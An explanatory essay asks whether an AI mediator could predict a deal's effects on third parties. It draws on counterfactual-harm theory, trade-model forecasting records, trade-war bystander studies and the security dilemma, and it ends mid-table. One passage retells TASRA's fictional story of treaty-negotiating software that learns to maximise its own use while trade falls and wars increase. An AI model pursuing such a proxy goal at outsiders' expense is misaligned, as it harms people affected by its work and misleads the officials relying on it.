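# Can an AI Mediator Reliably Foresee How a Negotiated Deal Will Affect Outsiders?

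## What the mediator has to predict

In mediation, someone from outside a dispute helps the people in it negotiate an agreement. A mediator carries messages, asks questions and suggests terms, but does not impose a settlement. Mediators between states have usually been diplomats, retired statesmen or organisations such as the United Nations. Researchers now ask how much of this work an artificial intelligence (AI) system could do.

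An agreement between two states can hurt people who had no say in it. Suppose an AI mediator promised to help only with agreements that do no serious harm to others. To keep that promise, it would have to predict, before anyone signs, how each agreement would affect everyone else.

Here, the parties are the two states that negotiate and sign the deal. The mediator is a separate system or person that helps them do so. An outsider is any state, group or person that the deal affects but that is not a party to it. Outsiders can live inside the signing states. For example, a town that loses its garrison is an outsider even though its own government signed the deal.

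Mediators have traditionally relied on knowledge about the parties. Hirblinger (2022), in *When Mediators Need Machines (and Vice Versa)*, describes mediators as information brokers who build trust and reduce uncertainty by giving the parties information. The uses of AI he lists mostly serve that role. They include sifting social media and geospatial data, collecting the views of people with a stake in the conflict, and recommending terms. To predict harm to outsiders, a mediator must know about states that are not part of the talks and may not answer questions, and whose reactions depend on an agreement that nobody has signed yet.

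### How a deal reaches outsiders

In a hypothetical case, A, B and C are neighbouring states. A and B are rivals, and their armies face each other across a common border. With a mediator's help, they draft a deal under which each abolishes its tariffs on the other's goods and both withdraw their troops from the border. C sells goods to A and fears A's army, but nobody has consulted it.

The deal can affect C through trade. Goods from B now enter A tariff-free, while goods from C still face the tariff, so some importers in A will switch from C's suppliers to B's. But the deal may also make A richer, in which case A will buy more from every country, including C. Economists have models for estimating the net effect and can test them against later trade data.

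The deal can also affect C's security. A might disband the divisions it pulls back from B's border, or it might station them nearer to C, and C's government cannot be sure which. C may respond by raising more troops, which A's generals will notice. The mediator has to predict a decision that C has not yet made, in response to intentions that A may be hiding or may not have formed.

The deal can also change who supports whom. While A and B were enemies, B had a reason to help C against A, and the deal weakens that reason. C may look for another protector, some larger state D, or make its own peace with A. If C turns to D, the deal also affects D and D's rivals, and the mediator has to consider them too.

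These channels affect one another. If C loses export income, it has less to spend on its army, and a protector may ask for trade concessions in return for protection, which changes the trade forecast. A mediator that runs a trade model and a security assessment separately will miss these links unless it uses the results of each in the other.

### The effect of a deal is a comparison

The effect of the deal on an outsider is the difference between what happens to that outsider with the deal and what would have happened without it:

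effect = Y(deal) − Y(no deal)

Y stands for whatever matters to the outsider, such as income, safety or lives. Only one of the two terms can ever be observed.

A mediator can therefore forecast sales correctly and still be wrong about the deal's effect. Suppose C sells A goods worth 100 million a year, and the mediator forecasts that C will sell A 80 million next year with the deal in force. The parties sign, and C sells exactly 80 million. If A's purchases would otherwise have stayed at 100 million, the deal cost C 20 million. If a recession in A would have cut them to 80 million anyway, the deal cost C nothing, and if the recession would have cut them to 70 million, the deal saved C 10 million. The customs records would be the same in all three cases. The mediator can also get the effect right and the level wrong, for example when an unexpected boom pushes sales 10 million above the forecast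 but would have added the same amount without the deal. An AI system's good scores for forecasting events are evidence that it can predict the level, but only indirect evidence that it can predict the difference the deal makes.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, gave this kind of comparison a mathematical form. They start from a standard account in philosophy, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off had nobody performed it. They then compare the outcome y of the action with the outcomes y* that a chosen default action might have produced:

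harm = Σ P(y*) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

U measures how good an outcome is for the person, and P(y*) is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given everything known about what actually happened. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the person ends up worse off, so a gain in one case cannot cancel a loss in another.

Richens and colleagues give a medical example. Half of all patients with a certain disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so comparing survival rates cannot distinguish them. But the first treatment kills nobody, while the second kills some patients who would have recovered without it, who make up 10% of all patients on the figures Richens and colleagues give. Compared with no treatment, the first has a benefit of 30 percentage points and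 no harm, and the second has a benefit of 40 points and a harm of 10.

The same lesson applies to C. Suppose the mediator correctly predicts that eight in ten of C's exporting firms will survive if A and B sign, and five in ten if they do not. The deal might still ruin one firm in ten, all of which would have survived without it, or it might ruin none. A mediator that promises no serious harm to outsiders has to specify whether it means outsiders on average or each of them, because the second promise requires much more knowledge.

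The mediator also has to specify what it is comparing the deal with. Richens and colleagues deliberately leave the default action open. One might compare a drug with a placebo, or a careless doctor with ordinary medical practice. For A and B, the obvious default is that the talks fail, but that has consequences of its own. The standoff may drag on quietly, or a border clash may turn into a war that sends refugees into C and closes A's market.

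Suppose C would sell 100 million if the standoff continued and 20 million if A and B went to war. With a 10% chance of war, C's expected sales without a deal are 92 million, so a deal that brings them to 80 million reduces them by 12 million rather than 20 million. With a 25% chance of war, expected sales without a deal are also 80 million, so the deal has no effect on C's trade on average. Whether a tariff clause reduces C's expected sales therefore depends on the probability of a war between A and B, which a trade model doesn't supply. A war next door would also do C more serious harm than lost sales.

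The mediator also has to predict what A and B would do if it refused to help, since it cannot stop them from signing a deal. If they would reach much the same deal through another mediator, its refusal would make little difference to C.

With these definitions in place, the work of screening a deal falls into four steps:

1. The mediator gathers evidence: trade figures, troop positions, similar cases from the past, and whatever A, B and C choose to tell it. All of them have an interest in what it comes to believe.
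2. It predicts what would happen to each outsider with the deal and without it, through trade, security responses and alliances.
3. It decides whether to let the deal through, by some rule that can cope with uncertain predictions.
4. It checks afterwards. If A and B signed, nobody will ever see the world in which they did not, and if the mediator stopped them, nobody will see the world in which they did.

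### What AI does in negotiations today

As of late November 2026, there is no publicly known case of an AI system mediating a dispute between states, though secret uses are possible. The uses people describe are supporting ones. In *How AI Is Changing War and Peace*, an overview from October, Williams (2026) lists forecasting crises, documenting atrocities, helping with scenario planning and consultations, monitoring ceasefires, and mapping divisive narratives online.

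The best-documented tool for drafting a peace agreement is the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator*, a public simulator from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Users assemble a draft from 20 possible terms, including NATO membership for Ukraine, limits on its army, relief from sanctions for Russia, and the use of Ukrainian pipelines to carry Russian gas to Europe. Ticks, crosses and question marks under each term show who would support it, oppose it or bargain over it. CSIS's research on ending the war also includes a report, *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, on using language models to summarise documents relevant to a settlement.

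CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* explains that the symbols are based on two scores from 0 to 10. "Satisfaction" is how well a term meets a stakeholder's core interests, and "negotiability" is how willing the stakeholder is to compromise on it. The researchers surveyed policy specialists and people close to the talks for the scores, and used a statistical model to even out differences between raters. They also set a minimum satisfaction for each stakeholder, below which it would probably walk out. A button highlights terms that might bring a failing draft back above that minimum.

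IADS's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025), a digest of an article in *The Economist*, reports that the simulator draws on a database of 374 peace agreements. UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, took the same figure from the same article. The database may well inform the project, but according to CSIS, the scores users see come from the survey, so the number of agreements doesn't show how well those scores have been tested.

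The simulator covers some outsiders, since two of the four stakeholders it scores, the United States and Europe, are not parties to the war. But the European Union and Britain are scored together, so a term that pleased Portugal and alarmed Estonia would get one middling score. Moldova, Georgia and Turkey have no score. The more basic problem is that satisfaction is an expert's opinion of how well a term suits a government's interests, not a forecast of what the term would do to anyone or a comparison with continued war. *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*, also from CSIS, raises the wider question of how to end the war without further destabilising Europe or creating openings for more Russian aggression.

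In November 2026 Kirill Dmitriev, who represents Vladimir Putin in talks with American envoys, described a more partisan use at an AI conference held by the Russian bank Sber. He said one can ask a model to sketch a diplomatic agreement and then ask how to make it "reflect the Russian position more", as translated in UNN's *Putin's representative said he is discussing the details of a peace agreement* (2026). According to UNN's headline, he is discussing the details of a peace with Ukraine in this way, but he does not claim this in the quoted words. Gândul, a Romanian news outlet that relied on the Russian agency TASS, notes that he did not say whether he had used AI in those talks. He also said that people must check what the models produce and that leaving everything to AI would be very dangerous for the world, as Obozrevatel reported in *Важный инструмент* ("An important tool", 2026).

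Dmitriev described an assistant to one party. The question he would ask it does not concern outsiders, and it need not, because a party's drafter works for that party. But outsiders may object once such a draft circulates. Gândul reports that a year earlier the United States had outlined a 28-point plan for Ukraine, based on a document that Reuters reported Russians had written, and that Ukrainian and other European leaders reacted strongly against it.

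The evidence on AI as an actual mediator comes from the laboratory. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) studies a simulated dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer says the seller sent the wrong one, the seller says the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. They can bargain over a refund, the two reviews and apologies. In all 164 disputes, a human volunteer played the seller and the language model GPT-4o played the buyer. Some pairs had no mediator, some had one of 50 untrained human mediators, and some had an AI mediator. The AI mediator used a small model to decide after every message whether to step in and a larger model to write what to say.

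| Condition | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | 55 | 47.3% |
| No mediator | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human mediator | 50 | 58.0% |

Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.53), so the experiment does not show that the AI produced more agreements. The AI proposed trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. It also seemed to increase the two sides' total gains when they cared about different things and so had more to gain from a trade, but that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

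The sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the AI's messages, but did not fall significantly after the human mediators' messages. This finding deserves some caution because another language model rated the emotion. Its ratings of anger agreed moderately with human readers' ratings, but its ratings of fear and sadness, which also counted toward the total, hardly agreed with them.

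Hale and Gratch measured the points the buyer and seller won, the emotions they showed, and whether they reached an agreement. The human mediators earned a bonus only if there was an agreement, and a larger one if it realized more of the possible joint gain. In the paper's example, the buyer strongly wants a refund and the seller strongly wants a negative review removed, so they trade one for the other and both score well. The results don't cover outsiders such as later customers, who might have read the review before buying from the same seller. If the review was fair, the deal hurt those customers and still earned the mediator a bonus.

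A developer who trained a mediator on scores like these would be teaching it to ignore the customers, though leaving them out was reasonable in an experiment on emotions. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) tells a similar, fictional story in which governments negotiate treaties through software that learns to maximise its own use. The software keeps settling small disputes, to the relief of the officials involved, while the treaties grow more complex, trade declines and wars become more frequent. The story proves nothing about real systems, but *TASRA* uses it to argue that an analysis of who benefits from an AI system needs at least four players: the system, its creators, its users, and one or more to represent the rest of society.

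*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studies AI assistance, not mediation, but its experiment includes a third player. In it, 243 people played a trading game in 81 groups of three. Each player holds coloured chips that are worth different amounts to different players. On each turn, one player proposes a swap and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to trade. Every trade therefore leaves one player out. That player keeps the same chips, but the green ones he hoped to buy may have gone to someone else, which puts him in much the same position as C when A starts buying from B. A trade can also help the player left out, by moving the green chips to someone more willing to sell them.

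Players could take advice from an AI, have it comment on their plans, or let it act for them. In games where it could act for them, people who never used it to make proposals realized 0.218 of the gains available to their group, against 0.179 for players in earlier games without AI, an improvement of 21.6%. The difference is suggestive at best (p = 0.16 after correction for multiple tests). Zhu and colleagues also warn that stronger players may have chosen to make their own proposals, and they found no such improvement among non-users in games where the AI only gave advice.

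Even if this result were solid, it would describe people who didn't use the AI, who are a different group from the people outside a given trade. A non-user could be a partner in half the game's trades. To find out how a swap affects the third player, one would have to replay the game from the same position many times, with and without the swap. That is feasible in a game with fixed payoffs, but the situation facing A, B and C happens only once and can't be replayed.

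## Predicting trade effects on outsiders

A deal's effects on C through trade should be the easiest to predict. Customs officers record cross-border trade product by product, and since the 1980s economists have used computer models to estimate the effects of trade deals.

### Who makes the sale

Suppose importers in A need a machine part. C's factories sell it for 100, and B's factories sell an identical part for 110. A charges a 20% tariff on both, so an importer pays 120 for C's part or 132 for B's. Importers therefore buy from C. Then A and B sign their deal, and A drops the tariff on B's goods. B's part now costs the importer 110, C's part still costs 120, and C's factories lose the sale.

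The economist Jacob Viner called this trade diversion in 1950. Purchases switch from a cheaper outsider to a more expensive partner because the partner no longer pays the tariff. This harms C and can also harm A. The importer saves 10 on each part, but A's treasury loses the 20 it used to collect, so A as a whole pays 110 for a part it used to get for 100.

Viner contrasted diversion with trade creation. Suppose A's factories make a tool for 115, while C could supply it for 100 and B for 110. With the 20% tariff, C's tool would cost 120 and B's 132, so people in A buy the domestic one. After the deal removes the tariff on B, they buy B's tool for 110. A pays less for its tools, and C loses no sales because it wasn't selling any of these tools to A before the deal.

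At these prices, C loses the machine-part sale only if A's tariff is above 10%. If A had charged 5%, C's part would cost 105, less than B's part costs without a tariff, and C would keep the sale. A could therefore protect C by cutting its tariff on C's part too. This is the idea behind the Kemp–Wan theorem, discussed later among rules that depend less on forecasts.

The arithmetic is simple, but the mediator may not know what B would charge. A publishes its tariffs, and its customs records show what C charges, but they may not include a price for B's part because nobody in A was buying it.

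A mediator that predicts C will lose the sale still has to predict how much the loss will hurt. If C's factory can sell the part to another country for 97, it loses 3 per part. If it can't, the owners lose their profit and the workers lose their wages until they find something else to do. How long that takes depends on the rest of C's economy.

### From one market to all of them

The switch from C's part to B's sets off further changes. B's factories hire workers and buy more steel, some of which may come from C. The hiring pushes up wages in B, which makes B's other exports more expensive, so C may win some of B's customers in other countries. The workers C's factory lays off may accept lower wages elsewhere, which makes C's other exports cheaper. If the deal makes A richer, A buys more from everyone. Some of these changes help C and others hurt it, and it isn't obvious whether the gains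 or the losses will be larger.

General-equilibrium models are meant to add up a trade deal's effects on outsiders. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016) explain in *Quantitative Trade Models* how economists build them. A modeller starts with input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other industry, such as how much steel machinery makers buy. The modeller then writes equations for how firms and households respond to prices, and chooses the numbers in those equations so that the model reproduces the trade, production and tariffs of a real year.

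The equation that matters most for C is the Armington formula, which treats each country's version of a good as a slightly different product. If A imports a good only from B and C, the formula is

Q = (a_B · q_B^ρ + a_C · q_C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here q_B and q_C are the quantities A buys from B and C, a_B and a_C reflect how much A's buyers like each version, and Q is the combined quantity of the good. The number ρ determines how easily buyers swap one version for the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity σ = 1/(1 − ρ) instead. If B's price falls by 1% relative to C's, A's purchases from B rise by about σ% relative to its purchases from C.

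In Viner's example the two parts were identical, so C lost the whole sale. With the Armington formula, C keeps some of its sales, and the elasticity determines how much. When A removes a 20% tariff on B's goods only, and producers don't change their prices, the ratio q_B/q_C grows by a factor of 1.2^σ. Suppose A bought equal quantities from B and C before the deal:

| Elasticity σ | Growth in the ratio of B's sales to C's | C's share of the two countries' sales after the deal |
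|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.44 times | 41% |
| 5 | 2.49 times | 29% |
| 8 | 4.30 times | 19% |

C loses 9 points of its share with the lowest of these elasticities and 31 points with the highest. The modeller has to estimate the elasticity from past data, and Kehoe and colleagues warn that the estimates can depend on the method.

This calculation did not use a_B or a_C, because the equal split before the deal already reflects what A's buyers like. Many current models use the same shortcut. They calculate the ratio of each new value to the old one, which requires observed trade shares and elasticities but not every country's productivity or shipping costs. *Quantitative Trade Policy in a Changing World* (Caliendo and Parro, 2025) calls this method "exact hat algebra", after the hats that economists write over such ratios.

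One drawback is that multiplying a share of zero always gives zero. A's importers bought no machine parts from B before the deal, so a model of that product alone would predict that they would buy none afterwards and miss the sale that C lost. Modellers mostly avoid this problem by working with broad industries, in which nearly every country sells something, but then they can't distinguish individual products.

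Finally, the modeller sets the tariffs between A and B to zero, and a computer looks for new wages and prices at which every market clears, meaning that people want to buy exactly as much of each good as firms want to sell. The difference between the old and new solutions is the predicted effect of the deal on every country in the model, including C.

Some standard assumptions in trade models make C look safer than it may be. *Trade and Jobs* (Rosnick and Baker, 2016) points out that these models usually assume an economy close to full employment. In such a model, the workers C's factory lays off find other jobs, perhaps at lower pay, so the model can't predict lasting unemployment in their town.

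Newer models account for how slow and difficult it can be to change jobs. Caliendo and Parro report that, in one of their models, competition from China eliminated about 550,000 US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 but raised average American welfare by about 0.2%. A mediator who can promise that a deal will do no serious harm on average may therefore still be unable to promise that to each person.

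### How well the models have done

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico took effect in 1994. Governments had relied mainly on general-equilibrium models to predict its consequences. Economists later compared the predicted changes in each industry's trade with the actual ones. According to Kehoe and colleagues, the correlations were often negative, meaning that trade tended to grow less in industries where the models had predicted more growth. An earlier evaluation by Kehoe, cited by Rosnick and Baker, found that the models also greatly underestimated how much NAFTA would increase trade overall.

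Models might have improved since then, so Kehoe and colleagues tested the standard Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP) model, which policymakers use widely, on four later agreements. For each agreement, they set the tariffs between the two partners to zero in the model and compared its predictions with how much each industry's exports grew between 2002 and 2015, relative to the exporting country's economy. They gave more weight to industries with more trade.

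They compared the model with a much simpler predictor. For each pair of countries, they identified the products that sold least before the agreement and together made up 10% of trade. They predicted faster growth in industries where these products made up a larger share of sales. This measure uses no information about tariffs, wages or production.

| Exports | Correlation of the GTAP model with actual growth | Correlation of the little-traded measure with actual growth |
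|---|---|---|
| United States to Australia | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Australia to United States | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| United States to Chile | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Chile to United States | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| China to Chile | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Chile to China | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| China to New Zealand | −0.36 | 0.61 |
| New Zealand to China | −0.09 | 0.48 |
| Average | −0.00 | 0.49 |

The simple measure did better for every pair. Kehoe and colleagues think this is because trade deals often turn products with small sales into products with large sales, an effect that standard models leave out.

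They also tested a newer model of NAFTA, published by Caliendo and Parro in 2015. Its average correlation was −0.01, against 0.33 for the little-traded measure, but its results varied widely between country pairs. The model did well on American exports to Mexico (0.54) and badly on Mexican exports to Canada (−0.68), and it beat the little-traded measure for three of the six pairs.

Removing the links between industries from this model barely changed its score for predicting which industries would grow most. But Caliendo and Parro say that ignoring either those links or the inputs that firms buy from one another cuts the estimated size of NAFTA's effects by more than half.

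Rosnick and Baker checked the US International Trade Commission's 2007 predictions for the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, which took effect in 2012. For 38 industries, they extended the earlier trend in trade and measured how far actual trade in 2013–15 departed from it. For American exports, they found no relation between the predicted and actual changes. For imports, one of their four calculations showed a statistically significant positive relation.

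They conclude that the predictions were clearly not a useful guide, a somewhat stronger claim than their results for imports support. Their baseline is also shaky, because it extrapolates from growth between 2006–08 and 2009–11, a period that includes the financial crisis.

None of these tests scored the predictions that matter most to C, because they measured only trade between the countries that signed. In the test of the four later agreements, Kehoe and colleagues combined every other country into a single "rest of the world". Such a model can't distinguish a deal that slightly harms every outsider from one that ruins C and benefits the others.

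Romalis (2005), in *NAFTA's and CUSFTA's Impact on International Trade*, studied outsiders' sales under NAFTA and its predecessor, the free trade agreement between Canada and the United States (CUSFTA). To isolate the effect of the tariff cuts, he compared changes in buying patterns in a country that had cut its tariffs with changes in one that had not. Using data on about 5,000 products, he found that the agreements raised North American output and prices in many highly protected industries by driving out imports from non-members, which is the effect Viner called trade diversion. The agreements changed trade volumes substantially but had only a modest effect on prices and welfare. A mediator should therefore expect some outside exporters to lose business even when the effects on whole countries are small.

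### Whether the models deserve their poor scores

Some economists think these correlations are an unfair test, because they also reflect recessions, inventions and crop failures, which a model of tariffs isn't meant to predict. In *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2025) propose a test meant to check a model only against what the policy caused.

Kehoe and colleagues ran into this problem. Petroleum went from 1.9% of American exports to Chile in 2002 to 33.6% in 2015, mainly because American companies had learned to extract oil by fracking. They left petroleum out of that comparison, along with Australian beef, whose price in the United States had risen partly because of mad cow disease. Similar but less obvious events must have affected the industries they kept in.

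Adão and colleagues calculate how much damage such events can do to a correlation. If a model predicts the effects of a policy perfectly, and those effects are unrelated to everything else that happens, its correlation with the actual changes is still only

1 / √(1 + V)

where V is the variance of the changes caused by other events, divided by the variance of the changes caused by the policy. If V is 99, a perfect model scores 0.1.

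Their alternative is easiest to see with four products. Suppose A raises its tariff on two of them, and a model predicts that this will raise their prices by 10 and leave the other two unchanged. The actual price changes are:

| Product | Predicted change | Actual change | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tariff raised | 10 | 60 | 50 |
| Tariff raised | 10 | −40 | −50 |
| Tariff unchanged | 0 | 50 | 50 |
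| Tariff unchanged | 0 | −50 | −50 |

The correlation between the predicted and actual changes is only about 0.1. But the model's errors average zero both for the products with higher tariffs and for the others, so it got the average effect of the tariffs right. If the errors had averaged 8 points higher for the products with higher tariffs, the model would probably have underestimated the tariffs' effect, provided there were enough products to rule out chance.

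With thousands of prices that all affect one another, the test takes six steps:

1. The researcher chooses tariff changes that had nothing to do with the other events affecting trade.
2. For each outcome, such as the price of one product, the researcher combines these tariff changes into a single number, z. Adão and colleagues give more weight to the tariffs that the model says should affect that outcome most. Statisticians call z an instrumental variable.
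3. The researcher subtracts each predicted change from the actual change, multiplies the result by z, and averages over all outcomes. In symbols, β = (1/N) Σ z_n(Δy_n − Δx_n), where Δy_n is the actual change in outcome n and Δx_n is the predicted one. If the predictions are right, β should be close to zero.
4. The researcher calculates how far from zero β could fall by chance.
5. If β is further from zero than chance can plausibly explain, the researcher rejects the model's predictions.
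6. If the model's errors take a certain simple form, β can also serve as an estimate of how far off the model is on average.

Adão and colleagues tried this on the trade war that the United States and China began in 2018. A leading model had estimated that the war cost the United States 0.04% of its gross domestic product (GDP). Across 24,193 prices and tariff revenues, the correlation between the model's predictions and the actual changes was 0.04. A perfect model would have the same correlation if V were about 600. Their own test gave a β of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.23 (p = 0.52), so they could not reject the model's predictions.

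This result is weaker support for the model than it may seem. In the researchers' preferred version of the test, β is in percent of GDP, so the standard error is almost six times the model's predicted loss. The test could hardly distinguish that loss from no loss or a small gain. It can catch some errors, since it rejected versions of the model with different assumptions about how readily foreign buyers give up American goods. It also rejected some of the original model's predictions when the researchers tested different kinds of outcomes separately.

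A correlation near zero doesn't prove that a model misjudged the deal, because other events, such as fracking booms and crop failures, also affect trade. But those events don't fully explain the models' poor results, since the little-traded measure was tested under the same conditions and averaged a correlation of 0.49. Some of that measure's success may come from forecasting growth that would have happened anyway, because products with small sales also tend to surge in periods of rapid growth without any trade deal.

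The test would be harder to use on the deal between A and B, because it requires tariff changes that are unrelated to other events. Negotiators often keep the tariffs that protect struggling industries. Those industries would then do worse than the others for reasons unrelated to the deal, and a correct model could fail the test. The test also needs data from after the policy took effect, so a mediator could use it to choose among models based on past agreements, but not to check a prediction about an unsigned one. In the trade-war application, the test checked predictions about the United States, which was a party to the trade war and not an outsider.

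### What happened to the bystanders

The trade war is also the best recent evidence on outsiders. In *The US-China Trade War and Global Reallocations*, Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied the exports of 48 other countries. The tariffs ultimately covered about $450 billion of trade between the United States and China. The trade war was roughly the reverse of the deal between A and B, because two countries raised tariffs on each other while tariffs on outsiders changed much less. One would expect bystanders to gain sales in the American and Chinese markets.

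Fajgelbaum and colleagues used data on about 5,200 product categories. For each exporter, destination and broad sector, they compared products on which the United States and China had raised tariffs with products on which they had not. For example, among Thailand's machinery exports to the United States, they compared the types that now faced a tariff if they came from China with the types that did not. They assumed that exports of the two groups would have grown at similar rates without the trade war. As a check, they found that growth in earlier years was broadly unrelated to the later tariffs.

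Bystander countries did sell more to the United States. When an American tariff raised the cost of a Chinese product by 10%, their exports of that product to the United States grew by about 3% more. Their exports to China barely responded to China's tariffs on American goods.

Bystanders also increased their exports of these products to countries other than the United States. This was surprising because a Thai factory that is already busy should have fewer goods to sell elsewhere when American orders rise. Fajgelbaum and colleagues suggest that in some countries higher output lowers costs, perhaps because firms build new plants or governments improve ports, but they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, they noted that the effects on bystanders were sometimes surprising compared with advance assessments.

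Countries also differed widely. On average, exports of the targeted products grew by 6.5% relative to other products, but the standard deviation across countries was 6.1 percentage points. The estimate was 14.1% for Thailand, 12.0% for Mexico, 2.6% for Canada and −11.7% for Ukraine. Thai goods seem to have replaced Chinese and American ones. Ukrainian goods seem to have been complements, which buyers use together with Chinese or American products, so Ukraine lost sales when the tariffs reduced purchases of those products.

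Analysts would normally predict these differences from what each country sells. When Fajgelbaum and colleagues assumed that all countries respond to tariffs in the same way and differ only in their mix of products, the predicted standard deviation was 1.4 points. In their full estimates, differences in how countries respond accounted for 80.5% of the variation. Standard trade models usually let responses differ between sectors but not between countries, so a mediator using such a model would miss most of the variation they found.

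Some of that variation may be noise, however. The standard errors for the four countries above range from 4.8 to 8.3 points, about as large as the spread across all 48. Estimating a separate response for each country can also produce more chance differences than assuming a common response. Some of the differences are probably real, but the true spread could be well below 6.1 points.

The results for individual countries were also uncertain in an earlier draft, which *How the US-China Trade War Affected the Rest of the World* (2022) summarises for the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. In that draft, exports showed a statistically significant rise in 19 countries and a significant fall in one. For the other 28, the researchers couldn't tell with confidence whether the trade war had helped or hurt exports, even though they had the trade data.

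The study also measures only how some products did relative to others. If a world slump had reduced all of Thailand's machinery exports equally, the comparison would not have shown it. A country could sell more of the targeted products relative to the rest and still export less in total. The estimates can't be used directly as a forecast for a peace deal either, because Thai factories that expanded during the trade war would not necessarily close when it ended.

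Governments have since changed more tariffs, giving modellers more to study. Caliendo and Parro, reviewing their own work in December 2025, report that in their models higher American tariffs narrow the trade deficit but raise prices and reduce what Americans can buy. They argue that such models remain essential for judging trade policy. But these results are simulations, so they don't establish how accurately the models predict effects on particular outsiders.

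### Sign, size and ranking

For a single product, a mediator can often predict whether the deal will raise or lower C's sales to A. If B makes a close substitute and A's tariff is much larger than the gap between B's price and C's, C will probably sell less than it would have without the deal. Romalis found this pattern in North America.

Whether C's total trade will rise or fall is much harder to predict. C may lose orders for machine parts and gain orders for steel. If C's goods complement B's, as Ukraine's seem to have complemented Chinese and American goods, a deal that increases B's sales could increase C's too.

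The size of the effect depends heavily on elasticities that economists know only roughly. An AI mediator could run a trade model thousands of times with different elasticities and report the range of results. That would be better than reporting a single figure, but it would not correct a mistake in every run, such as assuming that all countries respond alike.

The evidence is also poor for predicting which of C's industries will lose most. The standard models did badly at ranking industries even in trade between the signing countries. The little-traded measure did better there, but that doesn't show how well it would rank an outsider's losses.

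A mediator can still put a rough upper limit on C's direct losses without any of these models. Suppose C's GDP is 10,000 and it sells A goods worth 600 a year. Goods worth 450 already enter A tariff-free or are ones B can't make, and the other 150 are exposed to competition from B. At current volumes, C can lose at most 150 in sales to A, or 1.5% of its GDP, and its overall loss will be smaller if it can sell some of those goods elsewhere.

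The total harm could exceed this figure. If C's factories need large orders to keep their costs down, losing A's orders could raise those costs and drive away customers in other countries as well. The losses may also fall on a few people. If one town makes all the exposed goods, a loss of 1.5% for the country could mean that most of the town's workers lose their jobs. The mediator would need to know where C's exporters are, which trade statistics usually don't show.

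## Predicting how neighbours respond to a change in their security

The mediator can start from customs records to estimate C's trade losses, but it has no similar record of what C's government fears or of what C would do if A's troops moved closer. Political scientists do have a theory of how such fears arise and why they can lead to conflicts nobody wants.

### The security dilemma

In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, Herz (1950) described what he called the security dilemma among groups that live alongside one another with no authority above them. Each group fears attack by the others, so it builds up its own power. This makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst in turn.

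*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts national security with personal safety. A person who puts bars on the windows alarms nobody except burglars. But a British navy large enough to protect the country's shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended.

Jervis identifies two variables that make the dilemma better or worse. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than holding one's own. The other is whether states can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. Together they produce four situations, shown here for A and C:

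| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| C can't tell defensive moves from offensive ones | The most dangerous case. A peaceful A looks like an attacker, and C may not survive if it waits to find out. | C worries about A's moves but can protect itself fairly cheaply. |
| C can tell them apart | Aggression can succeed, but C gets some warning and needn't fear a peaceful A. | The safest case. Each can protect itself without alarming the other. |

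If A digs trenches along its border with C, C can see that they are no use for an invasion. Tank divisions are harder to interpret because they can defend A or invade C.

A mediator with good military data could still misclassify C, because C will act on what its generals believe, even if they are wrong. Before 1914, European leaders had seen Bismarck win quick wars with few losses and concluded that attack had the advantage. Jervis recounts that this belief encouraged them to arm heavily, recruit allies early and strike first. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave the advantage to defenders.

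### How peace between A and B can threaten C

Suppose A has ten divisions, six facing B and four facing C. After the deal, A withdraws the six, disbands two of them and sends the remaining four to C's border. A's army is now a fifth smaller, but the force facing C has doubled. Even if A kept those four divisions in barracks far from any border, C's generals would know that A could move them within weeks.

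The deal also frees money and attention. A can use the money it saves on its border with B to buy aircraft that can reach C. Its intelligence officers can switch from studying B's army to studying C's.

A's quarrel with B may therefore have been part of what kept C safe. Jervis describes a similar balance between France and Germany after the First World War. In principle, France might have been strong enough to defeat Germany while German armies were busy in Eastern Europe, but too weak to defeat Germany's whole army. Germany's safety from France would then have depended on what was happening on its eastern border.

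Peace between A and B can also make C safer. Before 1914, Germany had enemies on two sides and could not hold off both, so it planned to defeat one quickly and then turn on the other. If A is in that position, it has a reason to attack C early, and peace with B removes that reason. So even if the mediator knows that the deal frees troops, it can't infer from this alone whether C will be more or less safe.

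### Why C's response is hard to predict

Two governments can reach different conclusions about the same army. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as more of a threat than Britain did. Just after the first war, France was also willing to give up more for its security and kept a larger army. British leaders thought conciliation could make Germany content with the existing order. A count of German troops would not have predicted this difference. C's government may also hide what it believes, because admitting fear could lead A to pressure it.

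Knowing C's interests wouldn't settle the matter either. Jervis compares states to the hunters in Rousseau's Stag Hunt, who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a rabbit. Suppose A and C would both most like to avoid an arms race, but neither wants to be the only one without new weapons. One can give C's outcomes scores that fit this order:

| | A holds back | A arms |
|---|---|---|
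| C holds back | 4 | 1 |
| C arms | 3 | 2 |

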